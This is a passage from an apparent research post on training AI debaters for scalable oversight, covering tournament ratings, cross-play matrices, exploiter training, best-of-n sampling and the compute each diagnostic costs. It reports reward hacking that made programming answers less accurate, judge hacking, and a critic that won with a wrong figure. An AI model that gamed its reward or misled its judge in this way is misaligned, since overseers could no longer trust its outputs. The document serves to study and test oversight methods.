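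### What a tournament rating hides

Ratings are another way to show progress. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, and one of the two answers was wrong. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements, could see only the passages of the story the debaters quoted.

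The researchers played every checkpoint against every other, with each question debated twice so that the debaters swapped sides. They converted the results to Elo ratings and then to the probability of beating an average debater in the tournament. This probability rose from 31 per cent for the starting model to 67 per cent for the fully trained one. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which suggests that the debaters had become more informative as well as more persuasive.

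Elo ratings cannot represent cycles, so the rising figure would not reveal any that occurred. The paper also reports that the final model beats the starting model 82.5 per cent of the time. This adds little to the ratings, because odds of 67 to 33 and 31 to 69 already imply a win rate of about 82 per cent. It shows that the starting model was exploitable by at least 32.5 points, but puts no bound on the final model's exploitability. Arnesen and colleagues plot the head-to-head results, which would show a defeat by an earlier checkpoint that a rating would average with all the other matches.

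The "average debater", like the ratings, depends on which models are in the tournament. If the pool contained only the starting and final models, with the same rating gap, the final model would have a 68 per cent chance of beating the average debater. Adding eight copies of the final model would reduce that to 54 per cent, although neither model had changed. The figures of 31 and 67 per cent can therefore be compared with each other but not with figures from another tournament.

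The training method limits the evidence further. Training had two rounds. In each, the current model debated itself, and the judge's confidence determined which of two alternative speeches counted as better. A new model then trained on all the comparisons collected so far, starting from the same initial weights. Every trained checkpoint in the tournament comes from the second round, when the model trained on fixed data. No opponent was reacting to what it learned, so this was close to ordinary training on a single objective.

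The tournament shows that the second round improved on the starting model, which rules out a stall from the outset. It offers little evidence about cycling, because the learner responded to its opponent only twice over the whole project, and the rock-paper-scissors learner needs three responses to return to its first move. Arnesen and colleagues see signs that further training would make the judge more accurate still, so they do not claim convergence.

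Cycles may also have been unlikely in this version of debate. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and the researchers found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts. If the judge weighs each side's evidence separately, a debater's strength barely depends on the opponent, so the game is almost transitive and an Elo rating would describe it well. This would not hold in a debate decided by refutation, where the best argument depends on what the other side has said.

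To test whether the debaters had only learned to exploit their particular judge, Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Across checkpoints, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters, but only 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The trained debaters also quoted 96 per cent more words from the stories than the starting model did, whereas the models trained without an opponent quoted fewer.

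Changing the judge is a good test for exploits because it needs no further training. However, a high correlation can't rule out a weakness that both judges share, and these two came from the same developer. The correlation also measures only how similarly the judges rank the checkpoints, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence of whether they are right.

### A run that barely moved

It is easier to rule out a stall than a cycle. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes healthy learning in OpenAI's large attacker-defender run, where the attackers kept adapting as the defenders improved. By contrast, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports almost no learning in a small test of prover-estimator debate.

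In this form of debate, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken. The process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion weights on questions about long texts. The estimator's loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

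The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear trend. The prover's KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from its starting model, was almost perfectly flat. It began as an exact copy of that model, so the divergence would have risen if the prover had moved far away, even if it had then cycled at a constant distance. Large-scale drift or cycling by the prover is therefore unlikely, which leaves either a stall or an equilibrium very close to the starting point.

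Guan and Hou also ran the same debates with both models frozen, as a control in which any movement in the curves must be noise. The estimator's scores varied widely in the control, and only slightly less when the models were learning. Some of the best scores in the control were errors, because an estimator that failed to give a valid probability received a perfect Brier score of zero. A developer who didn't look at the transcripts could mistake a rise in formatting failures for better calibration.

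The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn, and argue that it is not only a matter of scale, but their evidence does not fully support this. The prover trained only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than 20 updates, and it was penalized for moving away from its starting point. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion weights trained for more iterations and did no better, but the 8-billion-weight run still stopped after 120. With so few updates, slow learning would look much the same as the mismatch they propose.

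They also describe the players as collapsing into uninformative equilibria. In a sample debate, the estimator's answers were close to 0.5 at every level. This suggests that a prover able to tell true claims from false ones could have exploited the estimator's uncertainty, but nobody searched for such a prover. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator separately and then freezing it, which would give the prover a stationary opponent. If a fresh prover then learned to exploit the frozen estimator, that would suggest the original prover had stalled in joint training. If the fresh prover still learned nothing after many more updates, the cause would more likely be noisy rewards or a prover too weak for the task.

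## What the diagnostics cost with large language models

Training a fresh prover against Guan and Hou's frozen estimator would take little compute, because each model had only 1 billion weights. For the models that developers most want to oversee, the same test can take as much compute as the original training run. Most of the compute goes to generating text, so a developer can compare the diagnostics by counting tokens.

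### Counting tokens

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer saves 20 checkpoints and plays 400 debates per pairing, and that the two debaters together write 5,000 tokens per debate. The developer also trains an exploiter for 8,000 steps, as many as in the OpenAI attacks, with 512 debates per step.

| Diagnostic | Calculation | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Band of immediate neighbours | 58 pairings × 400 × 5,000 | 116 million |
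| Five fixed opponents for each role | 200 pairings × 400 × 5,000 | 400 million |
| Full matrix, every Alice against every Bob | 400 pairings × 400 × 5,000 | 800 million |
| One fresh exploiter | 8,000 steps × 512 × 5,000 | 20.5 billion |

Training one exploiter takes about 25 times as many tokens as the full matrix and also requires computing gradients. It tests only one role of one checkpoint, with one random seed. Using three seeds in each role would take 123 billion tokens. A training run of 8,000 steps with the same batch size takes 20.5 billion, so training an exploiter for as long as the original models takes about as much compute as training them did.

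The other two diagnostics fall in between. Logging gradient norms takes no extra compute, but estimating them reliably near zero takes large batches because of the noise floor. Averaging over 10,000 debates at each of 20 checkpoints would take 1 billion tokens, more than the full matrix. Estimating the duality gap requires training two copies per checkpoint. If each trains for 500 steps, the shortest setting Grnarova and colleagues tried on GANs, the copies generate 2.6 billion tokens.

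### Checking the inputs against published runs

The best check on these figures is the debate project that ran alongside Kenton and colleagues' work. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used 512 debates per step, eight on each of 64 questions. In their longest format, the debaters generate up to about 4,500 tokens per debate. They also read about 10,000 tokens, because each turn starts with the prompt and the debate so far. Training computes gradients for about 8,000 tokens per debate.

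Wells and colleagues put the cost at around $2.50 per step, or $250 for a 100-step run, excluding the judge. At their prices, the full matrix would cost about $410. An 8,000-step exploiter in the critic's role would cost about $16,600, 40 times as much, because it also needs gradients for the critic's tokens.

Their run contained only 51,200 debates, while the full matrix takes 160,000, so a developer with a run that short should use a smaller matrix. Eight checkpoints with 100 debates per pairing would take 6,400 debates, an eighth of the run, but would double the standard error to 5 percentage points.

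Figures from larger runs support the other inputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model that trained on 512 outputs per step, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The main model, R1-Zero, has 671 billion weights and trained for more than 8,000 steps. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training six exploiters with the same compute each would cost about $1.2 million.

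An estimate of 5,000 tokens per debate is low for models that reason at length. If Alice and Bob each wrote 10,000 tokens, every total in the table would quadruple, but the ratios between diagnostics would stay the same.

Small experiments can take far less compute. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights trained for 24 hours on four GPUs, with six outputs per step and at most 4,096 tokens per output. At that batch size, even 8,000 steps would generate fewer than 200 million tokens. A developer could therefore try all the diagnostics on small models first.

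### Judges, storage and memory

The judge can write more than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per debate, and in their runs without Bob, the judge's visible response shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over training. At about four tokens for every three words, eight verdicts would take between 5,300 and 32,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 for the debate itself. The judge is a smaller model, so each token takes less compute, but a developer should still count them.

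Collecting fewer verdicts per debate can make win rates cheaper to measure. Suppose half the variance of a single verdict comes from differences between debates and half from the judge's randomness. A design with one verdict per debate then needs 1.8 times as many debates to match the precision of one with eight. If each verdict is 4,000 tokens long, the single-verdict design would use less than half as many tokens. With short verdicts, the two designs cost about the same.

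Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 671-billion-weight model takes 1.3 terabytes, and 20 checkpoints take 27. Storing them costs little compared with training, but the developer has to plan for it because unsaved checkpoints can't be recovered.

Memory matters more, because self-play uses one set of weights for both roles, while a match between two checkpoints needs two sets. The developer can avoid loading both at once by generating all of Alice's solutions first, then loading Bob to write the critiques. Each rebuttal turn requires switching models again.

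Swapping models in and out of memory is harder when training an exploiter, because it needs its opponent at every step. Training with Adam stores at least four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. A frozen opponent adds one more, which raises memory use by a quarter. Training two separate players at once would take twice as much memory as training one, which Kenton and colleagues list as a drawback of not sharing weights.

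### Fewer and shorter matches

A developer can save tokens by playing some pairings more often than others. The developer could first play 50 debates per pairing and compare the results with what the checkpoints' ratings predict, then play 1,000 new debates for each of the 20 pairings whose results most exceed the predictions. Each stage uses 100 million tokens, so together they use a quarter of the tokens needed for the full matrix.

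The first stage estimates win rates with a standard error of about 7 points. If ratings explain all the other results, a pairing whose true win rate is 20 points above its prediction has a nearly 90 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, while one only 5 points above has about a 17 per cent chance. Screening can therefore find a large cycle but will usually miss a shallow one.

Reusing turns also saves tokens. Suppose Alice's solution, including her reasoning, takes 3,500 of the 5,000 tokens, and Bob's critique takes the rest. If each Alice writes 400 solutions once and every Bob critiques the same ones, the full matrix takes 268 million tokens, a third of the original figure. Comparisons between Bobs also become more precise because they all critique the same solutions. But if an Alice happens to write an unusually good batch, she will look stronger than she is against every Bob.

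Dropping the rebuttals saves more but changes the game being tested. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate made the judge more accurate than hearing the proposer alone. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. But these models had not trained against each other. The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment learned to save its attack for the final turn, and a test without that turn would miss the tactic.

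### Cheaper exploiters

A frozen Alice who moves first can write her solutions in advance. Training a new Bob against a bank of 20,000 solutions would then require generating only his 1,500 tokens per debate, so 8,000 steps would take about 6.2 billion tokens instead of 20.5 billion. The developer should keep some solutions out of the bank for the final test, because Bob may learn weaknesses that occur only in those 20,000. This method doesn't work for training a new Alice against a frozen Bob, because Bob has to respond to each new solution.

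Exploiters may also need fewer training steps than the original run. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice. An exploiter trains against a fixed opponent and learns only one role, so neither restriction applies.

**Low-rank exploiters.** LoRA reduces the memory needed for training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. An exploiter trained as an adapter on the frozen checkpoint can also share the checkpoint's weights, but it still has to generate as many tokens as a fully fine-tuned exploiter.

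*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at minimal ranks. One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model in ways that need little capacity. But this evidence comes from ordinary training tasks, where the aim is to do well on average, so it gives little indication of whether a small adapter can learn a rare tactic that beats one particular opponent. Before relying on low-rank exploiters, a developer could compare them with fully trained ones on a model with a planted flaw.

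A warm start gives the exploiter the current opponent's weights, or those of an exploiter that beat an earlier checkpoint. The new exploiter can already play, so it may succeed much sooner, as the further-trained Go adversaries did. But it explores less, because it inherits the old model's gaps in strategy. Warm starts also make steps to exploit hard to compare, since some counts begin from a strong attacker and others from the base model.

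Once an exploiter gains clearly more than ε, the checkpoint has failed the gain condition and the developer can stop training the exploiter. The only drawback is that the exploiter's score at that point may be far below the maximum. Kirchner and colleagues stopped some of their training rounds once the sneaky prover succeeded and ran others for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps, and they saw no qualitative difference between the two approaches.

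Stopping exploiters that are failing is riskier. Suppose a developer trains eight exploiters for 1,000 steps each, continues the best two to 4,000 steps, and continues the better of those to 8,000. This takes 18,000 steps in total, instead of the 64,000 needed to train all eight to the end. But the procedure favours exploiters that improve quickly, so it could miss a subtle attack that produces no wins until late in training.

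### Best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for training

The substitute that takes the least compute requires no training. The developer samples n critiques from Bob, has the judge score each one, and keeps the critique that does best against Alice. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used best-of-16 sampling to strengthen their GPT-4 Turbo debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

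The selected critiques form a policy, so their win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable Alice is. As with the best of several exploiters, the developer should measure that win rate with new votes, because the highest of 64 scores is partly due to luck.

With best-of-64 against 400 of Alice's solutions, the debaters would write about 40 million tokens, roughly 500 times fewer than with a trained exploiter. The judge would score 25,600 transcripts, and if its verdicts were long, they could easily cost more than the critiques.

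Best-of-n can only move a limited distance from the policy it samples from. Let U be the share of Bob's possible critiques that score lower than the chosen one. For an ordinary sample, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its probability density is $nU^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio between the new policy and the old. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

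$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln U] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the average of ln U for the best of n samples is −1/n. Tied scores make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. At n = 64 it is about 3.2 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural).

If Bob now tries a tactic once in 10,000 critiques, a policy that always uses it is at least ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from his current one. With best-of-64, Bob would find the tactic in only about 0.6 per cent of debates, and he would need nearly 7,000 samples per solution to find it half the time. Reinforcement learning can reach that policy gradually, because each update makes the successful tactic more common in the next batch. Wells and colleagues make the same point about behaviours that a model almost never shows at first.

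Sampling is also uninformative if Bob has collapsed to one kind of critique, since 64 near-copies will score about the same. Drawing some samples from the starting model or earlier checkpoints reduces this problem.

### What best-of-n found in debate

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to imitate debate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The judge, a smaller open model that gave one-word verdicts, added about $3.

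The researchers then calculated what a player would choose under different amounts of selection, without sampling again. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, best-of-n selects it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-scoring solution has an 18 per cent chance of being selected. The critic's choices are made first, so each solution's score already reflects the critiques it would face.

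The experiments covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. As n grew, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points. Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly made the programming answers less accurate, which is the kind of reward hacking that researchers see in real training. Adding a critic counteracted this, but strengthening the critic through selection produced no significant further gain in accuracy in any of the three areas.

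The critic may still have been far from a best response. The gain condition concerns how often each player wins, but accuracy measures only whether the selected solution is right. A critic could win more debates without changing accuracy by attacking right and wrong solutions equally well. The experiment also applied only weak selection, up to n = 20 (a divergence of about 2 nats), and the debaters could not reason privately. Selection was separate for each question, so the experiment could not show whether a model might learn a general trick for fooling the judge across many questions.

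One of their examples shows how selection can reward a persuasive mistake. The proposer gave a wrong formula for the number of random steps it takes to visit every point of a branching graph. After a weak critique, the judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. After a stronger critique, which claimed that the formula gave 6 in a small case where the true answer was 4, the judge put the chance at zero. The correct answer in that case is 5, so the critic was right to reject the formula but used a wrong number to support its verdict.

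Each extra debate turn multiplies the number of model calls that nested sampling needs, but a convergence test only has to search over one side's outputs. The developer can freeze Alice's solutions and sample only Bob's critiques, or freeze Bob and select among Alice's solutions after averaging over several of his replies to each.

### Which diagnostics to run, and in what order

The figures below give each diagnostic's compute as a share of an 8,000-step run with 512 debates per step, excluding the judge and gradients. The shares are larger for shorter runs.

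| Diagnostic | What it can reveal | Cost relative to the run | Done with language models? | Main false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm for each role | Instability, collapse | Almost nothing to log; 5% for precise estimates at 20 checkpoints | Yes, to diagnose instability | A collapsed policy also has a tiny norm |
| Fixed opponents | Forgetting, some stalls and drift | 2% | Yes | Scores rise while other opponents could still win |
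| Band of neighbouring checkpoints | Early learning, short cycles | 0.6% | Yes, in debate | A long cycle looks like steady progress |
| Full cross-play matrix | Cycling, forgetting, drift | 4% | Yes, in debate | Converged and stalled runs look the same |
| Best-of-64 against one checkpoint | Stalls where a better reply is easy to sample | 0.2% | Yes, as a proxy for training | The better reply is too rare to appear |
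| Duality gap from short training of both copies | Gains within reach of the current players | 13% per checkpoint | Mainly on GANs; win rates for language models | Both copies are stuck where they started |
| Fresh exploiter | Any exploitable weakness it can learn | 100% per role, seed and checkpoint | Yes, against verifiers | The exploiter is too weak |

Arnesen and colleagues played the full matrix, and Kenton and colleagues played the band. None of the cheaper rows can replace the last one, but they can save a developer from paying for it too early. A sensible order is:

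1. Choose the held-out opponents before training, and test each checkpoint against them as soon as it exists. Log gradient norms and rewards separately for each role.
2. When the scores level off, screen the full matrix with a few debates per pairing and replay the most surprising results.
3. Run best-of-64 against the latest checkpoint, for both roles.
4. Train warm-started, low-rank exploiters for a few hundred steps in each role. Together, their gains also give an estimate of the duality gap.
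5. Check the full exploiter setup on a model with planted flaws. Then train fresh exploiters from several starting models, beginning with attacks on the role that the developer plans to deploy.

If any step shows a gain clearly above ε, the developer can go back to training without running the rest. Steps 1 to 3 use about 3 per cent of the run's compute, so repeating them several times is still practical.

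It also helps to check, before step 5, whether the judge responds to good arguments. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They tested only five pairs of models, so this is a hypothesis. But if the judge ignores critiques, every new Bob will fail against Alice however weak her solutions are, and the developer will have wasted a training run.
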